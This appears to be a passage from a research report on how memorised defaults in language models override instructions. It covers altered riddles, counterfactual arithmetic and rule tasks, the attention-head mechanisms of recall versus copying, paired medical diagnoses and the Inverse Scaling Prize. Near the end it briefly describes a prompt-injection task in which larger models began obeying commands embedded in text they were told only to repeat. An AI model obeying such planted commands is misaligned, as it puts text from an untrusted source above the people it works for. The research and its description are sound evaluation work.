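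The researchers gave nine models each of the 60 items ten times, always in a new conversation, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 adults six items each on paper, three real and three altered. Another language model graded the models' 5,400 answers, and its grades closely matched those of a person who independently graded 240 of them.

The models answered 84.9 per cent of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5 per cent correctly, compared with 50.5 per cent of the real ones. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and 90.8 per cent of their errors there came from looking for a trick. These figures count unplanned answers as correct if they also solve the riddle, but stricter marking produced the same pattern.

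Fascendini and colleagues then measured recall by giving each model the first 40 per cent of each real riddle and asking for the rest word for word. They chose 40 per cent after trying several lengths. The first 20 per cent was often too short to identify the riddle, and after 60 per cent little remained except a closing question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess.

| Model | Recalled nearly word for word | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
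|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that recalled a riddle better were more likely to solve it but less likely to solve the altered version. For each standard deviation of extra recall, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the original riddle and fell by 24% on the altered one. This is the study's best evidence that a stored answer displaces the right one, because if these models were just more capable, they would have done better on both.

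The effect is modest, however. An odds ratio of 0.76 would lower a 50 per cent chance of a correct answer to 43 per cent. Qwen3.5 recalled only one of the 30 riddles nearly word for word and still got half the altered ones wrong. Much of the default must therefore be a response to riddles in general, whose answers usually involve a trick, and a recall test doesn't measure that part. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered 86 per cent of the altered ones correctly, so a strong memory of the original doesn't make the error inevitable. In the log-odds model, the altered words had a larger s for Gemini.

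The researchers ran all nine models with their thinking modes off, so the results describe models that answer without working through the problem first.

The comparison with people is less informative than it looks because the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew the riddle. The people who remained had no memorised answer to resist, as their score of 50.5 per cent on the real riddles confirms. A fairer comparison would use people who knew the originals by heart, and Reason's egg-yolk game suggests that many of them would slip too.

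The study also doesn't determine why the models failed. The researchers didn't ask them to restate the altered riddles, so some errors may be misreadings. Several altered riddles still end with a question about how something ordinary is possible, which invites anyone to look for a trick.

### Earlier evidence from *Embers of Autoregression*

The idea that frequency in training text predicts errors goes back to McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) in *Embers of Autoregression*. They argued that a language model keeps traces of its training in next-word prediction even when its user wants something else. They predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones, and worse when the correct answer was improbable text. They tested these predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks.

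Their clearest case is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every shift, but people mostly use shifts of 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3. It decoded only 2 per cent with a shift of 2, even though the prompt stated the shift and gave an example.

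Sorting tasks help separate the difficulty of reversing an order from the effect of the reversed order being rare. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in C4 as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32 per cent in reverse. For numbers, descending order is only about 1.5 times as common as ascending order, and GPT-4 scored 80 and 82 per cent on the two. Reversing an order is therefore not hard in itself, but the models did badly where the reversed order was also rare.

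Many of these failures show a lack of practice rather than capture by a default. When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it produced a fluent sentence that had little to do with the message, instead of decoding the message with a common shift. In one example with a shift of 12, the correct output was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

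A Pig Latin example comes closer to a capture error. Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", but versions differ in what they add to words that begin with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the version that adds "yay" to these words, and it wrote "inay", "ofay" and "artay". It followed the general rules of Pig Latin but used an ending from a more common version.

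GPT-4 was more accurate when the answer was more probable, even when the task stayed the same. When messages were encoded by shifting each letter 13 places, it decoded 51 per cent of them if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 per cent if it was a jumble of words.

A year later the same group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that the gap between common and rare tasks had almost closed. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. A gap between the two sorting orders also reappeared when the task was made harder by using only words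 that began with the letter i.

The model also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare kind of acronym than on the common one, though it got nearly all of both right. Reasoning length can therefore serve as another measure of a default's pull. If a model always obeys an instruction but reasons for much longer when the instruction opposes a habit, the default is still there and may override the instruction when the task gets harder or the model has fewer tokens to reason with.

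These models are long out of date, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still in use. *The Riddle Riddle*, which shares an author with *Embers of Autoregression*, applies the same reasoning to models from 2026.

### Recall and copying inside the model

Researchers have also looked inside models for the competition between learned defaults and the prompt. Most of these studies replace the instruction with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital. The model can recall "Warsaw" from its training or copy "London" from the prompt.

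Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired every country with every other country's capital, which gave nearly 63,000 prompts. Pythia-1.4b, a small model whose training text is public, copied the false capital in 26 per cent of cases and recalled the true one in 43 per cent. It recalled the true capital more often for countries that appeared frequently in its training text, as the idea of default strength predicts. It also copied the false capital less often when that capital was a famous city, so the pull of the prompt depended on its content.

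To find where the competition took place, Yu and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, small units in each layer that carry information from earlier words to the position where the model is about to write. The heads' outputs add up, so the researchers could calculate how much each of the 384 heads raised the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London". One head strongly raised the relative score of the memorised answer. When they multiplied that head's output by −0.7, the model copied the false capital 86 per cent of the time and recalled the true one 4 per cent of the time, and the effect of frequency disappeared.

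Pushing the model toward recall was harder, as strengthening the same head raised recall only from 43 to 50 per cent. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in its subtitle, which states that copying is easier to induce than recall.

The head was also a specialist. It mainly promoted geographical words, and the same adjustment failed on a set of facts about other subjects.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used a wider range of facts and a prompt that reads more like an instruction, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a very small model, wrote "Google" in 96 per cent of such cases. The attention heads that favoured the true answer attended to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score, but hardly raised the score of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied two of the model's more than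 33,000 attention values by five, the model gave the true answer in 50 per cent of cases instead of 4 per cent. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, adjusting three values raised the figure from 30 to 50 per cent.

If instructions work in a similar way, a default can override an instruction because the model suppresses the requested answer despite having read it. That would fit the finding that an agent can restate a rule correctly and still break it. Nobody has yet shown this for instructions, and later work has narrowed the original result.

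Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed the main findings on the two original models but found that the adjustment worked best on products whose names contain the maker's name, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". In most other subjects, the models still usually gave the false answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, similar adjustments raised true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Rephrasing the second sentence as a question raised GPT-2's true answers much more, from 5 to 50 per cent, because the model could no longer complete a sentence it had just read.

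The heads don't have fixed roles either. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) identified the four heads in Gemma-2b that contributed most to copying a false claim when the prompt stated it in one sentence. When a whole paragraph supported the claim, two of the four pushed the output towards the memorised answer instead.

In their next experiment, they switched off heads that each contributed to the false answer and measured the probability of the true one. It rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head off and 0.24 with three off, then fell to 0.14 with ten off. If the effects added, as the log-odds model assumes, switching off more heads should have kept raising the probability. Each head's contribution depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so switching off one head changes what later heads do. The log-odds model therefore gives a reasonable first estimate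 for one instruction against one default, but a poor estimate of the combined effect of several reminders and warnings.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes models trained to answer either from the prompt or from memory, as instructed. In each model, a single direction in one layer's internal activity encoded which source the model was following, and moving the activity along that direction changed the answer. The same direction worked in related models without the special training. This suggests that the choice of source can have a simple representation even though many attention heads carry it out.

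The newest and broadest of these studies gives reason not to quote one number for a whole model. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on capitals with their 31 models. Larger models generally relied more on memory, as Yu and colleagues had found, but the effect of a country's frequency was clear in only 17 models, and it disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Perhaps models trained on that much text have learned even obscure capitals so well that frequency no longer matters, or the word-frequency tables matched their training text poorly.

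Fine-tuning reduced reliance on memory by about 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family but increased it by about 21 points in the instruction-trained version of Ministral-3. Rewording the question while keeping the false statement the same changed how often a model relied on memory by as much as 95 points. To diagnose a failure, an investigator should therefore measure the default in the exact prompt that failed, with only the instruction removed.

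### When following the default may be sound inference

Some of these errors may be reasonable guesses. People misremember riddles and mistype words, so a model that receives an odd version of a famous riddle might conclude that the sender meant the original, and answer that.

Bayes' rule shows when this guess would be right. Let F mean that the sender wants the familiar riddle, A that the sender wants the altered one, and w the words that actually arrive. Then

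P(F | w) = P(w | F) P(F) / [P(w | F) P(F) + P(w | A) P(A)].

Invented numbers can illustrate the case of the cowboy who rides out on Monday. Suppose a million people send the riddle. Of these, 999,000 want the original, but 2 in 1,000 of them write "Monday" by mistake, which makes 1,998 messages. The other 1,000 people want the altered version, and 900 of them write it correctly. Of the 2,898 messages with "Monday" in them, 69 per cent come from people who wanted the original, so on these numbers the trick answer is the better guess.

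The result depends heavily on the starting figures. If 1 sender in 100, rather than 1 in 1,000, wanted the altered version, only 18 per cent of the "Monday" messages would be errors. A researcher who tests models on altered riddles always wants the altered answer, but a model can't detect with certainty that it is in such a test.

The same calculation can be done in log-odds. Before the model reads the altered word, the odds in favour of the default are 999 to 1, a log-odds of 6.9. The altered word lowers this by 6.1, leaving 0.8, which is a probability of 69 per cent. This is the log-odds model again, with the default as the prior belief and the altered wording as the evidence against it. Capture and sound inference are therefore hard to separate, because both predict that errors rise with default strength.

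Fascendini and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that the distinction doesn't matter, since either way the models fail to examine what the problem requires. That is a fair judgement of the models' reasoning, but the distinction matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. A model that has guessed wrongly about the sender's wishes needs better information about them, while a model following a habit may already have all the information it needs.

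*Embers of Autoregression* describes a third possibility. McCoy and colleagues also use Bayes' rule, but for tasks in which the input allows only one correct answer, such as decoding a cipher. The answer's prior probability should have no influence there, but if the model processes the input imprecisely, several answers will seem possible and it will lean towards the most probable one. They claim only that models' errors should look as if they came from this calculation, not that models carry it out. The account resembles Reason's idea of under-specification. Leaning towards the probable answer in this way isn't sound inference about what the sender meant, because someone who sends a coded message about plans is unlikely to have meant one about the apocalypse.

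Four kinds of evidence can help to separate a guess about the sender from capture.

- **How plausible a typo is.** One wrong word turns the cowboy riddle into its altered version. Another riddle in the set describes a map, which has cities but no houses and forests but no trees, and its altered version simply lists cities, houses, forests, trees, water and fish. Nobody would type that by accident. If models are correcting typos, their errors should be concentrated in the riddles with one-word changes.
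- **A statement that the wording is deliberate.** Suppose the message adds that "Monday" is not a typo, and that 1 in 1,000 of the people who mistyped would add this, against 1 in 10 of those who meant it. The share of senders who wanted the original falls from 69 to about 2 per cent, and a model that is guessing at their wishes should change its answer. The investigator should compare this with a general reminder to read carefully, which might reduce capture errors but says nothing about typos.
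- **A separate question about the sender.** In a copy of the conversation, the investigator asks which version the sender probably wanted. A model that is correcting typos should choose the familiar one about as often as it gives the familiar answer. A model that says the sender meant "Monday", then explains that Sunday is a horse, is not acting on its own best guess.
- **What the model writes.** Some models state in their reasoning that an odd instruction must be a typo. This supports the inference account, although a stated reason may not be the real cause.

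Existing results are mixed on whether models weigh claims sensibly as evidence. Du and colleagues expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and measured how often models accepted them. Claims that cited an authority were more persuasive than average, and hedged claims or reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive, as they would be to a sensible reader. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions also tended to accept fewer false claims. But a tone suited to a small child was among the most persuasive, even though it is no evidence that a claim is true. The 95-point swings that Fouilhé and colleagues obtained by rewording a question are also difficult to explain as careful weighing of evidence, though an opening such as "Of course" might reasonably invite the well-known answer.

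Both studies used claims about the world, which a model may be right to reject. An instruction such as "Write dates day first, with full stops" can't be false in the way that "The capital of France is London" is, and no ordinary typing error would produce it. The typo account is therefore most plausible for famous riddles with one changed word and least plausible for rules in an instruction file. A model could still guess that whoever wrote the rule had only British suppliers in mind. That would be a mistake rather than a slip, and a sentence saying that the rule applies to American invoices too should correct it.

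## Testing with altered versions of familiar tasks

When a model fails an altered riddle, it may have misread the changed words or taken them for a typo. These explanations are less likely in a counterfactual test, where researchers tell the model which rule of a familiar task they have changed, such as the number base used in addition. They then compare the results with those on the ordinary task.

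### Building a test item

In ordinary base-10 arithmetic, a column of digits carries when it reaches ten. In base 9, it carries at nine, and the digit 9 doesn't exist. Suppose a prompt explains this and asks for 58 + 67.

In base 9, the right-hand column of 58 + 67 gives 8 + 7, which is fifteen, or one nine and six, so the model should write 6 and carry 1. The next column gives 5 + 6 + 1, which is twelve, or one nine and three, so the correct answer is 136. A model that adds in base 10 will write 125.

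The investigator has to choose the numbers with care. The sum 21 + 34 comes to 55 in both base 9 and base 10, so it can't show which rule the model used. The sum 27 + 35 comes to 63 in base 9 and 62 in base 10, but a model that used the right rule and miscounted by one could also write 62. The sum 58 + 67 comes to 136 in base 9 and 125 in base 10, so a small miscount is unlikely to produce the base-10 answer.

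Another wrong answer to look for is 114. A model can convert both numbers to base 10 (53 and 61), add them and convert the total back. If it writes 114, it read the numbers in the correct base but didn't convert the total back.

The altered task should be as hard as the original, because otherwise a drop in accuracy may only reflect the extra difficulty. For example, adding column by column takes the same steps in base 10 and in other bases, but converting to base 10 and back adds steps, so the two tasks are never perfectly matched in difficulty.

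The investigator also needs to check that the model understood the new rule, by asking a much simpler question that depends on it. For example, the investigator can ask for the number after 28 in base 9, which is 30. A model that answers 29 may not have understood the rule. This check is stricter than asking the model to restate the rule, because the model has to apply it once.

The last step is to count how many wrong answers would be correct under the old rule. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 base-9 sums right. The first gives the base-10 answer in 35 of its 40 errors. The second does so in only 3 of its 40, and its other errors are scattered. Despite their equal accuracy, the first model is mostly failing because it follows the old rule, while the second is bad at base 9. A reminder about the base might help the first, but the second probably needs worked examples or a calculator.

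### The 2023 results

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied most of this method to eleven tasks, testing GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and Google's PaLM-2. For addition, they used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. In the unfamiliar bases, they kept only sums whose answer differed from the base-10 answer.

The table gives some of GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to think step by step.

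| Task | Changed rule | Correct on ordinary version | Correct on altered version | Correct on comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out what a Python program prints | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | The rule about the number on each card is inverted | 100% | 61% | 96% |
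| Finding objects in a room | North and south change places | 98% | 71% | 100% |
| Logical deduction | The premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension check, so misunderstanding the new rule explains only a small part of the drop. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the chess task, so that result is worse than it looks. When GPT-4 had to answer without working through the steps, it got every base-10 sum right but only 23 per cent of the base-9 sums.

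Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. But they measured accuracy and did not count how many wrong answers followed the usual rule. A model that got 61 per cent of base-9 sums wrong may have been adding in base 10 or making other arithmetic errors.

Their drawing task provides some evidence of both. They asked GPT-4 to write code that drew an object upside down or on its side. GPT-4 drew a house and a penguin without turning them, even though it had passed the comprehension check. Its altered cakes and unicorns were simply poor drawings.

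Human judges also rated the drawings, requiring the correct orientation only for objects with a natural way up, such as houses. For these objects, GPT-4's success rate fell from 93 per cent to between 21 and 44 per cent, depending on the rotation. For the others, it fell from 76 per cent to between 58 and 70 per cent. The much larger drop for objects with a natural way up is consistent with GPT-4 often drawing them that way, although it may have turned some of them the wrong way.

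### Less practice with the new rule

A model may do badly at base-9 arithmetic because it has seen little of it, rather than because it defaults to base 10. Some of Wu's own results support this explanation. GPT-4 got 60 per cent of sums right in base 8 and 74 per cent in base 16, both common in computing, compared with 39 per cent in base 9 and 57 per cent in base 11. Base 10 was the familiar alternative every time, so the model's familiarity with each new base explains these differences more easily than a tendency to default to base 10.

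Worked examples also helped, and including sixteen of them in the prompt raised GPT-4's score in base 9 to 88 per cent. The examples could have reminded the model which base to use as well as taught it how to use it, so this result fits either explanation.

The same disagreement arose over letter puzzles. In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West gave models a shuffled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r. In a typical puzzle, a model might be told that "x y l k" becomes "x y l w" and asked what "b f z t" becomes. The last letter moves one place forward in the shuffled alphabet, so the answer is "b f z n". GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on these puzzles than on ones with the normal alphabet. Critics took this as a sign that the models' success on the normal puzzles came from similar examples in their training text.

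Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled puzzles require a model to count positions in a list, which language models did badly at the time. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to find each letter's position. Its accuracy then roughly matched that of the 196 people who took the test. This suggests that the normal alphabet did not prevent GPT-4 from solving the puzzles once it had help with counting.

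However, the two conditions differed in more than how the counting was done. Without code, the prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas with code, GPT-4 usually reasoned at length first. That reasoning could have helped it avoid falling back on the normal alphabet, as well as helping it count.

The wrong answers would help to settle the matter, because in the puzzle above a model following the normal alphabet would write "b f z u", while one that miscounted might write "b f z j". Webb and colleagues examined the errors and found that 46 per cent of GPT-4's errors followed some other valid rule, compared with 39 per cent of people's in an earlier study. But this figure doesn't separate answers based on the normal alphabet from the rest.

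Another useful control is an unfamiliar task with no old rule to compete with the new one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) includes puzzles with shuffled letters and puzzles with an alphabet made of symbols. A model has little practice with either, but only the letters have a familiar order. If the model does equally badly on both, lack of practice is enough to explain its errors. If it does clearly worse on the shuffled letters, the normal order is probably interfering.

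Lack of practice can also contribute to capture, because a stronger routine more easily displaces one that has had little practice. The diagnosis therefore depends on whether the errors follow the old rule, and an investigator doesn't have to show that the model is equally skilled under both rules.

### Counting the answers that follow the old rule

*The Riddle Riddle* sorted errors by type. Three other studies from 2026 also compared wrong answers with the answers to the original tasks, with rather different results.

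Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (*When Models Ignore Definitions*, 2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro 30 short problems in logic and circuit design. Some problems redefined a familiar symbol. In the algebra of true and false statements, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". In one problem, the models had to simplify AB + A′B with AB redefined to mean A + B.

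Under the new definition, the expression becomes A + B + A′ + B, which equals 1 because either A or A′ must be true. Under the usual definition, it simplifies to B. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B, while Claude followed the new definition. Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the errors, since applying the new definition takes only one substitution and a step taught in any introductory course.

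Claude failed differently. One problem described a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. A real NAND gate gives 0 in that case and 1 in all others. Claude rejected the description and used the standard behaviour. Thota and colleagues count this as an override of the definition, but Claude disputed the definition openly, so its departure was reasoned. It may even have been right to suspect an error, because someone could easily write that description by mistake.

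These cases show that models from late 2025 could still follow an old definition, but not how often they did so. On the redefinition problems, two of the models got six of seven right and Gemini got five. The researchers recorded one response to each problem and did not test ordinary versions of the problems for comparison.

In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed existing mathematics problems on a much larger scale and found that models rarely gave the original answers. For example, an original problem might ask for the cost of 4 pens at £3 each. The reversed version would say that some pens at £3 each cost £12 in total and ask how many there were. A model that had memorised the original might answer 12 instead of 4.

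Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models on six sets of problems. Reversal had no consistent effect on accuracy, and some models did better on the reversed problems. On the reversed versions of MATH-500, a widely used set of competition problems, the models averaged 56 per cent correct and gave the original answer 2.9 per cent of the time, which is about one in fifteen of their errors. Some of those errors may not have come from memory, since the reversed problems include the old answer as a given.

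Memory still seems to have played a part. Models repeated the original answer more often on MATH-500, which dates from 2021, than on problems from 2025 (0.4 per cent) or 2026 (0.2 per cent), which they were less likely to have seen in training. In one case, a model correctly worked out −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and after a nonsensical calculation gave 20, the original answer. But most errors on reversed problems have some other cause, and someone who saw only a drop in accuracy could easily have blamed memory for all of them.

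### Paired diagnoses

The largest set of errors that do follow the old answer comes from medicine. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The descriptions in each pair are nearly identical, but the decisive evidence differs, which changes the correct diagnosis. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for sticking to a familiar solution when it no longer fits.

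In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, stabbing chest pain, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. He smokes, and someone in his family has had a collapsed lung. In the original description, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the altered description, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot in the lung. The model in this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

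Chen and colleagues calculated how often a model that had diagnosed the original case correctly gave the same diagnosis for the altered case. They call this the bias trap rate, and for GPT-5 it was 52 per cent.

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3 per cent of the original cases correctly and got both cases right in 15.8 per cent of pairs. So when it got the original case right, it also got the altered case right 29 per cent of the time (15.8 divided by 54.3). In the remaining 19 per cent, it gave a third diagnosis. The same calculation gives these figures for other models.

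| Model | Correct new diagnosis | Old diagnosis | Some other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 22% | 54% | 24% |

When GPT-5 misdiagnosed an altered case, it gave the old diagnosis nearly three quarters of the time, and the remaining errors were spread across 47 other diseases. Across all the altered cases, it chose the old diagnosis nearly twice as often as the new one, whereas a model that ignored the changed finding and guessed between the two would choose each about equally often.

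Lack of practice with a new rule is a poor explanation here because both diagnoses are established and a history of blood clots is a well-known warning sign of a clot in the lung. The pairs also seem reasonably sound, since four doctors reviewed 1,500 of them and judged 96 per cent valid on every point they checked.

The cases are hard, though. Chen and colleagues chose patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable in the source data, and even the best ordinary model got only about half of the original cases right. Some of the old diagnoses may therefore have remained defensible after the change.

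These errors also aren't clearly capture errors. The changed finding is evidence about a patient, not an instruction to the model, so overlooking it would be a mistake rather than a slip. GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive finding in more than 35 per cent of its errors. In the rest, it mentioned the finding but gave it too little thought or explained it away.

The study did not check comprehension by asking each model what the decisive finding suggested before asking for a diagnosis. The closest it came was in building the pairs, when GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each altered case pointed to the new diagnosis, and at least two had to agree. In the main test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the old diagnosis more than half the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 46 per cent of the time. Models can apparently recognise the right diagnosis when someone proposes it but fail to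 reach it themselves. The judging step is a weaker test than an open question, though, because the judges knew the intended answer.

Chen and colleagues had some success with a system that made Qwen3-32B list the patient's findings separately and check each possible diagnosis against them. The system also drew on worked cases from the same source. The bias trap rate fell from 43 to 34 per cent, and accuracy on the original cases rose from 40 to 69 per cent. When several copies of the model instead took different roles and debated the case, the bias trap rate fell only to 40 per cent, and accuracy on the original cases dropped to 30 per cent.

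### Model size and the familiar diagnosis

Chen and colleagues argue that larger models learn the usual patterns so well that they are worse at abandoning a first impression. They call this "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They point to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest accuracy of the ordinary models on the original cases but also high bias trap rates.

Within model families, the rate did not change consistently with size. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 54 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter model to 43 per cent in the 32-billion one, and was also 43 per cent in the 235-billion one. In the Lingshu family, it rose from 37 per cent in the smaller model to 54 per cent in the larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model when Chen and colleagues tested it, had a lower rate than most. Across all the models, they found no meaningful correlation between size and robustness.

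The Lingshu figures also show that the bias trap rate can be misleading on its own, because a weak model may seem to resist a default when it is just making other errors. After getting an original case right, the smaller model gave the correct new diagnosis 21 per cent of the time and the larger one 22 per cent, so the smaller model was no better at noticing the change. It had a lower bias trap rate only because more of its wrong answers were diseases that fitted neither case. The Redefine task and Inverse IFEval, which require models to go against familiar meanings or habits, test more directly whether size matters.

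### Where models have closed the gap

On simple tasks with a clearly stated rule, some models no longer do worse when the rule changes. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on a soccer shootout in which two teams take five shots each. The model reads a commentary and names the winner. In the ordinary version, a team scores a point when it hits the net. In altered versions, it scores by missing, the lowest score wins, or the teams shoot a net at a ball. Every version needs only a little counting, so the difficulty hardly changes.

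The two models in the study's reasoning category, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra, each played 100 matches under each of seven sets of rules and made no errors. Six of these sets were altered, so each model's true error rate on such matches is probably below about 0.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers placed in another category, also had a perfect score.

Some older models did much worse. Gemma-2-27B named the right winner in 81 per cent of ordinary matches but only 48 per cent of those in which misses scored. Albright and colleagues did not report how many of its wrong answers named the team that would have won under the ordinary rule, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model was applying that rule. They also found that some models were more uncertain when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. They acknowledge that this does not show a bias towards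 the real-world rule, since models can be wrong by chance.

The design allows such a count, but some matches are uninformative. If both teams hit the net equally often, they also miss equally often, so the match is a draw under either rule. With five random shots each, this happens in about a quarter of matches. A model that always used the ordinary rule would therefore still score about 25 per cent, so an investigator should leave out the draws when counting old answers.

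The altered rules "misses score" and "lowest score wins" produce the same winner in every match, because each team takes five shots and the team with the fewest hits always has the most misses. Yet Gemma-2-27B scored 48 per cent under "misses score" and 78 per cent under "lowest score wins", while GPT-4.1 mini scored 100 and 78 per cent. Difficulty evidently depends on how a rule departs from the familiar one, not only on whether it conflicts with the usual winner, and the harder departure differs between models.

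The perfect scores fell in a second version of the test, in which the prompt included three solved examples. DeepSeek-R1 got 98 per cent of ordinary matches right but 88 per cent of those in which misses scored. Albright and colleagues were unsure why nearly every model did worse with examples. A likely reason is that they drew this version's questions from those that the fewest models had answered correctly in the first. The scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, but they show that a model with a perfect score on one set of questions can still make mistakes on harder ones.

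Wu's tasks, like the soccer matches, give the model the new rule in full and let it work through each step. The 2023 scores are weak evidence of how current models would do on them, especially since o1-preview had nearly closed several similar gaps by 2024. In the medical cases, by contrast, the model is not told that a familiar case has changed, and it has to notice one decisive finding among many that still fit the old diagnosis. None of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, including the leading ones of 2025, came close to closing the gap on these cases.

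## Checking whether larger models and longer reasoning help

When an agent keeps falling back on a default, an obvious thing to try is a larger model or more time to reason. The medical cases did not settle whether a larger model helps. Either change could plausibly help or do harm.

Larger models memorize more of their training text and predict common patterns more confidently, so many of their defaults are stronger. They also follow instructions better. In the log-odds model, the error rate depends on whether default strength or instruction following grows faster. The figures below are invented.

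| Model | Default strength | Strength of the instruction (s) | How often the default wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.95 | 2 | 72% |
| Large | 0.99 | 6 | 20% |

The default gets stronger with each increase in model size, but the medium model makes the most errors because its default has grown stronger than its response to the instruction. Someone who tested only the small and medium models would conclude that size makes the problem worse.

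Longer reasoning could help the invoice agent catch its error. The agent could draft the entry 03.04.2026, compare it with the rule and change it to 04.03.2026. But it could also notice that the supplier is in Chicago, conclude that the rule covers only British suppliers and leave the wrong date in place. That failure would be a mistake rather than a slip.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The best-known evidence that larger models can do worse than smaller ones comes from a 2022 public contest that offered prizes for tasks showing this effect. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. The organisers tested the 99 entries on models whose training computation varied by a factor of about 100,000. They awarded eleven third prizes but found no entry strong enough for a first or second.

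McKenzie and colleagues attribute four of the eleven tasks to a "strong prior", which is close to what this report calls a strong default. In three of these, an instruction directly opposes something the model has learned. The model chooses between two answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

Resisting Correction asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly, including any error. In one item, the model has to copy "prios", a misspelling of "priors". Small models usually copied the error, while larger ones corrected it more often. Copying declined more steeply with model size in two series of models fine-tuned to be helpful or to follow instructions. Fine-tuning may have strengthened the habit of spelling correctly more than it strengthened obedience to this instruction.

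In Memo Trap, a model has to give a familiar saying a new ending. For example, it has to write a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow", which normally continues with "fonder". In most model series, larger models did steadily worse, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. The task is flawed because a model that chose "fonder" might have been starting a longer sentence that ended in "heavy".

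The Redefine task changes the meaning of a common symbol. One item defines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, so the correct answer is 4 rather than 3. The trend was noisier on this task, but the largest model in every series did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the series it scored at or below chance.

The small models' scores probably overstate their ability to follow instructions. A model with no strong habit of writing "priors" can copy "prios" from a few lines earlier without understanding the instruction.

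The fourth task, Prompt Injection, shows that models can make more errors as they become more inclined to follow instructions. The model must repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them, and it then receives a sentence containing a command. With more training computation, models improved at first, then got worse as they began to obey the command. Under the earlier classification, this is a conflict between instructions.

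### A trend that reversed

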